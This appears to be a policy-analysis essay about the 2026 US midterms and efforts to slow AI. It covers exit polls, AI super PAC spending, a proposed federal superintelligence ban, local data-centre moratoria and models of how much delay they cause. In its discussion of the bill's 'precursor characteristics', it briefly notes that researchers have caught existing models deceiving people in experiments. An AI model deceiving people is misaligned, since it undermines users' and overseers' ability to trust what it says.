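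The networks share a single survey, so the second report does not independently confirm the first. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the research firm SSRS conducted it for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS Now. SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews before election day and 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states. With so many interviews, random sampling error is small, but an unrepresentative sample could still skew the results. The panel company Verasight (2026) supplied 52,414 interviews, and some of its panellists had joined through internet advertising rather than being selected at random. SSRS weighted the combined data to correct for this.

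The survey measured something broader than fear of superintelligence. *FOX News Voter Poll 2026 Launches New Multi-Network Election Research*, Head Topics' summary of Fox's version, lists "artificial intelligence and data centers" as a single item. Voters angry about their electricity bills would have ticked it, as would those afraid of extinction. People could also call any number of issues crucial. When Jain's pollsters let voters choose only two issues, 6 per cent chose AI.

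CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans. The issue did not decide their votes, so legislators have less to fear from them than the 56 per cent suggests.

### Did supporters of AI lose because of AI?

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) makes the bolder claim that the lawmakers most in favour of AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine scored every member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) based on votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters.

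That figure is the share of losers who were boosters. The claim depends on whether boosters lost more often than other Republicans, and Newsweek doesn't give the loss rate for either group. It reports that Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres, against 1.97 for Democrats. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, which sorted 118 Republicans and 134 Democrats by their attitude to the technology, also calls the results "strikingly partisan". Boosters are therefore probably common among both winning and losing Republicans.

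Whether Newsweek found anything depends on a missing figure, the share of all House Republicans who are boosters. If it is 80 per cent, 15 House Republicans picked at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40 per cent of the time. If it is only 60 per cent, that would happen less than 3 per cent of the time. Even with that figure, one would have to compare boosters with sceptics in similar districts, because the losers mostly held competitive seats.

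Newsweek's Senate figures are worse. It counts two boosters among five defeated Republican senators and calls this 60 per cent, but two out of five is 40 per cent. One of the two, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not a sitting senator.

A survey of 1,000 adults from August 2026, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), gives somewhat better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Most of that gap could arise because more Democrats than Republicans oppose data centres (76 per cent to 52), but opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The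 researchers could not tell whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. A voter who had already decided to punish the president's party might then have adopted its opponents' view of data centres. Only 13 per cent of respondents gave distrust of AI or the industry as their reason for opposing data centres, while 28 per cent mentioned the environment.

The result also has larger explanations. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that immigration enforcement had gone too far and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. His party would probably have lost seats even if data centres had not been an issue.

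Politicians may still act as though AI had decided the 2026 midterms. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of the industry's money, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). He has an interest in their believing this. But legislators react to what they think voters will punish, so a mistaken belief about the midterms could affect their votes in 2027 as much as a correct one.

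### What the industry's money bought

Two networks of super PACs (groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates) fought over AI regulation.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
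| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

These totals come from NDTV Profit, and the Public First total is the group's own figure. Together they add up to at least $117 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, but that figure covers only House and Senate races, which probably explains much of the difference.

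Much of Leading the Future's money went to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it, so its success rate of 85 per cent is less impressive than it looks. In the competitive South Carolina Senate race, groups linked to the network spent more than $4 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

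White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts 12 competitive races with a result. The side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of them. The industries spent $74.7 million on those losses, but more than $64 million of it was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race. That leaves only about $10 million for the other defeats, and part of that also came from cryptocurrency groups. The AI industry therefore did badly in competitive races, but it spent relatively little in them.

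The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. The industry-backed Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported regulation.

The victory also had other downsides. Afterward, OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections.

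Opponents of data centres had money as well as public opinion on their side. According to Newsweek, Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, more than the two AI networks spent combined. That advertising produced some of the salience that the exit poll recorded, which may fade when the advertisements stop.

Money may also be more useful for blocking laws than for electing legislators. AI regulation needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election, so lobbyists need only 41 senators to block it.

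### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill combines a pause, a ban and a new federal department. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, summarises its main terms.

The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the bill generally defines by a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips running at full speed would need about 12 days. By the usual estimates, GPT-4 passed this level in 2023, so the threshold would cover the leading companies' main models but not most smaller systems. The head of the new department would adjust it every year.

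During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released. They could apparently keep selling models already on the market. But the ban on modification could prevent them from fixing dangerous behaviour in those models, which they often do by retraining.

The pause would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, even if nobody had shown that advanced AI was safe. Staffing a new agency can take years if politicians obstruct it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who refused to staff the new department would prolong the pause, so one who sided with the industry would do better to staff it quickly with sympathetic officials, who could write lenient rules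 and raise the threshold.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Under the bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could be barred from the industry for 10 years. The government could also break up offending companies, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Business regulation is often weak because rich companies can treat fines as a cost, and the bill avoids this by threatening executives personally.

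The House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation in the next Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, wants Democrats to put it at the top of their agenda on the first day.

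### What exactly would be illegal?

The bill would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that either surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

Officials or courts would have to settle much of what the first test means. They would have to decide whether a model must surpass the average person or the best expert in each field, which is much harder, and list the fields before they could say what counts as "most" of them. TechRadar notes that computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would also have to decide when improvements across many tasks had gone too far. A developer facing 20 years in prison would want to know before training a model whether it would be illegal, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

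The second test has a worse problem, which is that no one can safely check whether a system is able to destroy humanity. A regulator would have to infer that ability from milder behaviour, and the company's experts would dispute the inference.

The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this difficulty, because they also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Such abilities are easier to test, and a limit based on them would apply earlier, perhaps too early. Researchers have caught existing models deceiving people in experiments, so a strict reading could outlaw products that millions of people use, while a loose reading could permit almost any system.

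Joy and Kurzweil disagreed in 2000 over how broad such a prohibition should be. The bill uses three limits, based on compute, warning signs and superintelligence itself. Only the compute limit is easy to apply, since a company can estimate the number of operations in advance, but it is also the least closely related to danger.

President Trump made the word "superintelligence" less useful in September, when he ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Franzen notes that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI, so it did not declare that today's chatbots surpass human minds. But a voter who hears officials call every AI system superintelligent may well think a ban on superintelligence would take away her chatbot.

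### The president and the votes

Trump opposes almost everything in the bill. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models and, in The Standard's summary, rejects "overly burdensome" regulation. At the United Nations in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A week later he and the heads of leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for company-run safeguards, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but it created no regulator with legal powers.

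President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats before the election, so if Democrats gained seven and lost none, they and their independent allies will have 54. They would need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. A simple majority of senators could abolish that requirement, but overriding a veto would still take 13 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

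Some Republicans want strict rules. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has proposed that developers submit frontier models to the Energy Department before releasing them, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, argued for restrictions at an event where Sanders also spoke. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that "we cannot have a moratorium", according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). He thought companies that wanted to slow down should simply do so. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, called for immediate action to slow AI down but did not commit to a ban.

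Democrats might not be united either. On the Newsweek scorecard in *Media Monitor* (2026), they average 3.9 out of 5 on competing with China, close to the Republicans' 4.4. A law that opponents can portray as helping China would lose some Democratic votes. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

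Congress has defied the industry and many Republican leaders once before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) describes later attempts to revive the ban. The vote shows that unpopular help for AI companies can fail by a huge margin. But those senators were preserving powers the states already had, so the bias towards inaction helped them. When Trump tried to limit state laws by executive order instead, House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the order. AIP's *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026) lists 35 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans.

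### The case against strict laws

Critics of strict AI laws first point to the benefits people would lose. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* five months before the Sanders bill, calls AI's possible gains to humanity enormous. It mainly criticises Hawley's proposal to let the Energy Department consider nationalising models it thinks too dangerous. The article argues that fewer people will work to advance the technology if the government can seize models that turn out too good.

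The same reasoning applies to a department that can block the release of a finished product. Investors would put less money into larger models if officials might forbid their sale, but Sanders would see this as a reason to support the law. Neither side disputes that the law would discourage development, so their disagreement is about how dangerous the models are. Delaying a cancer treatment by three years would be justified if it prevented extinction, but terrible if it achieved nothing.

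As a senator, JD Vance raised a different objection, warning that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition. The pause could do this, because companies with a released model could keep selling it while newcomers could not train one to compete. Reviews and approvals would also be easier for a company with a large legal department. But if the leading companies profited from an enforced pause, they would have less reason to fight it, which might make the law easier to pass.

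Critics also say that rules in one country would help developers in others. Casar acknowledged hearing this objection to a compulsory pause without an international agreement, including from people in the technology industry. TechRadar reports that OpenAI prefers capability limits that rise gradually as safety techniques improve. These would slow a company only when its models improved faster than its safeguards, whereas the bill would stop work on the most capable systems before the rules were written.

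### Laws that already exist

Laws already passed mostly tell developers to publish plans and report accidents.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Power to stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
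| European Union's AI Act (duties for large models since August 2025) | Strictest duties generally above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents; protect models from theft | None, though officials can have a model withdrawn from sale in the EU |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | 10²⁵ operations or more | Stop work until rules exist; then get approval before release | Yes |

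Above 10²⁵ operations, the European law requires developers to do more paperwork and testing. The Sanders bill uses the same threshold but would require developers in the United States to stop.

These duties take some staff time, but they cost little compared with building the product. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, and OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Colorado's 2024 law, which the new congressman Manny Rutinel helped write, has even less to do with the pace of development. As passed, it dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

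Stronger versions of the two state laws contained a prohibition that could have delayed a model, but neither version was enacted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Supporters' polls had found majorities in favour, while a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, with very different wording, had found more people against. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, then signed Wiener's milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature also passed a prohibition on releasing unreasonably risky models, as part of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to remove the prohibition.

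Even when a government stops a product, development can continue. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. During that time, OpenAI's researchers could keep working on the next model. Losing access to a large market for a long time would be more serious, because it would reduce the income that pays for training.

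California's SB 53 could slow a company indirectly, since it penalizes developers that break their own published safety plans. If a company promises not to train beyond some level of risk without better safeguards, the state can hold it to that promise. But companies write these plans themselves and can revise them, and the threat of penalties gives them a reason to promise less.

Congress may well begin with harms voters already know. In April, Reason judged that the AI bill most likely to become law was Hawley's GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and had 12 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would not limit the training of larger models. Wlezien's model predicts that if it passes with a lot of publicity, some voters will feel the government has dealt with AI and will press less for further regulation, at least until more capable systems alarm them again.

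## Can local opposition to data centres slow AI?

AI researchers can work unnoticed in any office with an internet connection, but a large data centre needs hundreds of acres of land, as much electricity as a city, often a lot of water for cooling, and permits from officials who answer to local voters. People with no say over what OpenAI or Google trains can therefore refuse to host the building where the training would happen. Many Americans did so in 2026. So far they have threatened only a small part of the expected computing capacity, and losing it would probably delay AI by weeks.

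### Where the veto comes from

A developer usually needs a city or county to approve the land use, a utility or grid operator to approve the connection, and a state agency to issue environmental permits. Any of them can hold up the project. Governors influence several of these decisions, because they appoint utility regulators and have a say over tax incentives, as The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) explains. A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by building a private gas plant, but the plant needs an air permit.

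A local veto covers only one place, and developers routinely apply at several. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that requests from large new users to connect to Texas's grid totalled 63 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 and 474 GW by June 2026, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. New York City's demand peaks at about 10 GW. Many of the developers have no customer yet. McEntush works for Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund the campaign for light AI rules, but he is surely right that many of these projects will never be built, since the requests exceed five times the most power the grid has ever supplied at once. If a developer applies in four towns for one data centre and one town refuses, the data centre may still be built in another.

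### What voters decided in November

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before officials approve large industrial projects.

Trackers differ on the total number of measures, but all show that the industry lost nearly everywhere. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, and Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 47 in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. For the whole of 2026, the election website Ballotpedia found at least 50, and 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November had gone against development (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*).

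These were mostly small places. Slade and colleagues count 265,967 votes, an average of fewer than 6,000 per measure, with 77 per cent for restrictions. Residents put more than half the measures on the ballot themselves, so opponents in these places were already organised. Even so, the result is close to national opinion. In an August poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home (Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026)).

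The successful ballot measures against data centres included outright bans, temporary pauses and a limit on water use. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), despite its headline, counts at least six outright bans. Two of these were in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where they passed with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. A ten-year measure in Kansas forbids data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Other places adopted pauses, such as one of 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) is therefore wrong to describe all the successful measures as bans or halts.

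The most common approach was to cap electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. This allows a conventional data centre but excludes the campuses of hundreds of megawatts that companies build for AI. In practice, it comes closer to banning frontier training than many measures that sound stricter.

The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal reports that some of the measures were advisory votes, which only urge officials to act. A council can ignore such a vote, though its members may have to face the same voters later. The totals combine advisory and binding measures, so they do not show how many of the 40 successes a court would enforce. Even binding measures often do not stop existing projects, because state law in many cases protects developers who already have their approvals.

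Developers can also sue. Hill County in Texas imposed a one-year ban on data centres in rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026).

### Governors and the Texas pause

A state government can stop far more data centre capacity than a town can. In Texas and Georgia, Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium (a pause on new approvals or construction) won governorships their party had not held for decades. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, including 88.4 GW in Texas.

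The Texas pause began under a Republican, Greg Abbott. In August the grid operator stopped approving large new data-centre connections while it audited its queue. On 21 September the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits to data centres, which also affected projects that planned to generate their own power. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, and two weeks later, on 17 November, the regulator resumed its reviews. The grid operator's hold continued, and its audit report was due by 10 December, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

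Several other states have paused data centre development or plan to, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026); Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026); KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026); and KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

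| State | What the pause covers | Latest position, November to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | New data centres above 50 MW | Governor Hochul imposed it in July |
| Texas | Approvals for large grid connections | On hold since August |
| Texas | Environmental permits | Lifted on 17 November; Hinojosa promises a new pause from 19 January |
| Oregon | Air and water-discharge permits | On hold until July 2027 |
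| Georgia | All new construction | Governor-elect Bottoms has promised it |
| Ohio | Projects that fail to meet certain conditions | Governor-elect Acton has promised it |
| New Mexico | New large-scale projects | Governor-elect Haaland has promised an order on her first day; legislators are discussing 18 months |
| Colorado | Data centres needing hundreds of megawatts | A legislator is drafting a bill |

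Most of these pauses would end once legislators write new rules. Hinojosa wants developers to hire union labour, stop using non-disclosure agreements and meet conditions on household costs (Bickerton 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). A Texas bill backed by a majority of state senators would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from September 2027. Hinojosa has also said she does not think she can stop projects already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).

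A pause may attract politicians who want weak rules afterwards. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium in New Mexico in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival". By December its supporters included Nathan Small, who chairs a powerful finance committee and had backed Project Jupiter, a data-centre campus for Oracle and OpenAI, early on. Lara Cadena accused late converts of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Small replied that he was responding to constituents' concerns about water and electricity.

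### How much has opposition stopped?

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition through public documents. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. For the next three months the figures were 45 projects and $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations that followed sustained opposition. It found that projects worth at least $260 billion were cancelled in this way in the first nine months of 2026, about half of that in the last three of those months.

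The estimates in gigawatts are much smaller. In September, the research firm SemiAnalysis found about 20 GW of projects in places with local restrictions, but expected the restrictions to delay only 1.5 GW. Barkin and colleagues at the firm explain that most projects had legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the pause. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* gives a similar figure, 2.3 GW.

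Much of the gap arises because the trackers measure different things. A developer who gives up after a few angry meetings adds to Heatmap's total without any town passing a ban, and a town that bans data centres may never have had an application. The dollar figures also represent less capacity than readers might assume. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026) estimates that the data centres started this year will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Since developers started 38 GW in the past 12 months, each gigawatt must cost at least $26 billion, and $260 billion would pay for 10 GW at most. The capacity would be larger if developers left the chips out of their announced costs, or if the total included the many projects with no published price. Some of the projects in the $260 billion were probably speculative and would have failed anyway.

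Cleanview uses satellite images to record when builders start work on foundations and steel. It found that they started 8.4 GW of capacity between July and September, down 28 per cent from the previous quarter's record. In October they started 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly figure so far. The dip may partly reflect local opposition, but The Week's *Data centers* lists shortages of workers, gas turbines and grid capacity as well. If a project is waiting two years for turbines, a six-month pause on its permit may not delay it. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than the pauses will.

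Future pauses could have a larger effect. If Texas stops issuing permits from January until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad expects that to delay about 3 GW of capacity, or about 7 GW if agencies are slow to clear the backlog. If the pauses last a further year, the United States would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running a year later.

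Barkin and colleagues are more worried about 2028. About three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the leading states was under construction by November, but most of the 62.2 GW they forecast for 2028 was not. Texas accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the 2028 total. They also expect much more construction than Rystad, which forecasts about 72 GW for the two years combined. The firms therefore disagree more about how much developers will build than about how much opponents will stop.

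### Do opponents object to AI or to the building?

Most people who explain their opposition cite the effects of the data centres themselves. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones that residents nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres. In a Gallup poll cited by Slade and colleagues, 72 per cent mentioned the environment or quality of life. Conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups have united over water, pollution and shrinking farmland, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. Junie Joseph, the legislator drafting Colorado's moratorium, said that "the concern is not about the technology itself".

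CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. This would make sense if people weigh a data centre's drawbacks against AI's benefits, since someone who sees no good in AI has no reason to put up with the noise. Anger about a local project could also lower people's opinion of AI. And some people who worry about superintelligence may talk about water instead, because a planning board can act on a complaint about water but not on one about superintelligence.

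The timing suggests that unease about AI is not the main cause of the growing opposition to data centres. According to Heatmap, Americans were roughly split over having a data centre nearby in 2025, and three-quarters opposed it a year later. Over about the same period, the share who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only two percentage points. The most likely main causes are rising electricity bills and the number of new projects.

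If people mainly object to costs, developers can try to cover those costs. Ohio's Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised to halt projects until the legislature passed protections that included free electricity for nearby residents (Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*). In July a US House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Barkin and colleagues worry less about such conditions than about pauses, because a developer can meet a condition and keep building.

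Money does not always overcome local opposition. Loudoun County in Virginia gets about 39 per cent of its budget from taxes on data centres, yet in October Amazon dropped a plan to build four more there after residents objected. Amazon had paid $427 million for the site, and it promised never to put data centres on it (Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026)). The next day, President Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend". Payments to individual households might win support where county taxes do not, since the taxes benefit everyone in the county but the noise affects only the neighbours.

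Votes against data centres are poor evidence of reluctance to build superintelligence. Someone can vote for a ban in Urbana and not mind the same company training the same model in Arizona. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, opponents defeated a 27,000-square-foot project, far too small for training a frontier model, and got a planned park reinstated.

A refused permit removes the same capacity whatever the motive, but the motive affects what would make opponents relent. Neighbours who object to their electricity bills may accept the data centre once the company pays for the power, even if nobody has shown that its models are safe. Proof of safety would not satisfy anyone who objects to the noise. Still, people who fear AI have found allies among these opponents, and something concrete to oppose. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public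 policy, who thinks data centres have given Americans a tangible way to fight back against technology companies.

### From lost capacity to lost time

Suppose AI computing capacity grows by a factor of *g* every year, and refusals remove a share *b* of it once. The remaining capacity is (1 − b) times what it would have been. To catch up with where it would have stood, it has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − b), which takes

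delay = ln(1/(1 − b)) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all capacity disappears and capacity doubles every year, the delay is exactly one year. Faster growth makes the delay shorter, because the industry replaces what it lost sooner.

The right value of *g* is uncertain. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of four to five a year up to 2024. Companies achieved this partly by giving single models a larger share of their chips, so total capacity grows more slowly. Epoch estimates that it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

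Construction data suggest an even lower figure for the United States. Cleanview counts 65 GW of data centres operating and 58 GW under construction. If builders finish those 58 GW in two years, and nothing else, electrical capacity will grow by about 38 per cent a year. Newer chips also do roughly 40 per cent more work per watt each year, so computing capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year. This probably understates the growth of AI capacity, because many existing data centres do other work.

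| Share of capacity removed once | Delay at g = 2 | Delay at g = 3.3 | Delay at g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 weeks | 12 days | 9 days |
| 25% | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |

The top row corresponds to Rystad's forecast for long pauses, in which capacity reaches 170 GW instead of 177. Even that reduction may overstate the effect on AI worldwide, since the forecast covers only the United States. If growth had slowed to 1.5 times a year by then, the same loss would mean a delay of about five weeks. Removing 25 per cent of capacity would be far harder. A quarter of everything operating or under construction in the United States is about 31 GW, which is more than half of the capacity now under construction, and few of the pauses affect projects that builders have already started.

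The formula assumes that growth resumes at its old rate, that nobody makes up the lost capacity, and that companies keep using the same fraction of their chips for training. It also assumes that progress depends only on computing capacity, not on better algorithms.

A lasting fall in the growth rate would cause much longer delays. At *g* = 5, capacity rises a hundredfold in 2.9 years. At *g* = 2.5 it takes 5.0 years, a delay of more than two years, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the slower growth lasts. But to cut growth from 5 to 2.5, opponents would have to stop five-eighths of new capacity every year. If they stopped a quarter each year, growth would fall from 5 to 4 and the hundredfold rise would take five or six months longer. If growth started at 2, blocking the same share each year would delay the hundredfold rise by about 19 months.

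Opponents might also slow growth by making data centres more expensive. Virginia will require large power users to make 14-year commitments and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt for contracts signed from January 2027. A one-gigawatt campus could therefore need up to $1.5 billion in collateral, which would deter a speculator with no customer. A frontier developer already spending $26 billion or more on such a campus could probably afford it. Rystad thinks these terms will outlast the pauses and affect speculative projects most.

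### Moving the work and protecting the training

Developers can make up for a refusal by building elsewhere. About half of the capacity that Rystad expects but that is not yet under construction is in states with no statewide pause or change of regulator, led by Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana. Moving still takes time, because the new site needs its own land, permits and power, and residents there may object too. Data Center Watch found opposition groups in 49 states, and Google has had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry.

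Companies can also split their work among smaller sites. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 MW while their largest ones face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Some of these smaller sites would fit under the 25 MW caps that voters approved in November. They are well suited to answering customers' questions, since a modest group of chips can handle each one. Training the largest models is harder to divide because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly. A company could therefore answer customers from small sites and keep its big campuses for training.

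A company that loses computing capacity can choose which work to cut. Suppose it uses 30 per cent of its chips to develop new models and 70 per cent to serve customers, then loses a quarter of its capacity. It can leave development untouched by cutting customer service from 70 to 45 per cent of the original capacity, a reduction of about 36 per cent. Customers would get slower answers or pay higher prices, but the next model would arrive on schedule. The company could not protect development indefinitely, because it would lose revenue that pays for later models and might lose customers to a rival with more chips. In the short run, though, local refusals could reduce the AI services people use every day while doing little to delay the more capable systems that some of them fear.

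## Does competition between companies and countries cancel reluctance?

Cadets and staff at West Point told David Chalmers that the US government would not try to prevent superintelligence, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. They said that, from the government's point of view, smarter-than-human AI built by China would be far riskier than its own. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood what could follow.

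The usual objection to slowing AI is now that a rival country would build it anyway, and companies say much the same about one another. Even a developer that sincerely dislikes what it is building may carry on because it expects a rival to build it otherwise. Whether competition cancels reluctance depends mostly on whether rivals share that reluctance and can see what each other is doing.

### Two developers and a choice

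Take two equally able developers, each of which can pause or continue. The numbers below are invented payoffs for the developer choosing the row.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | −1 |
| Continue | 4 | 1 |

Both would rather pause together (3 each) than continue together (1 each). But each side gets more by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival continues. So both continue and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

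Now let reluctance add a cost *c* to continuing. It might come from an executive's conscience, from resignations or from angry voters. Against a rival that pauses, continuing pays 4 − *c* instead of 3, so it is worthwhile only if *c* is below 1. Against a rival that continues, it pays 1 − *c* instead of −1, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below 2. That gives three ranges:

- Below 1, both continue. They like it less than before, but they do it.
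- Between 1 and 2, each prefers to do whatever the other does.
- Above 2, both pause, even if they distrust each other.

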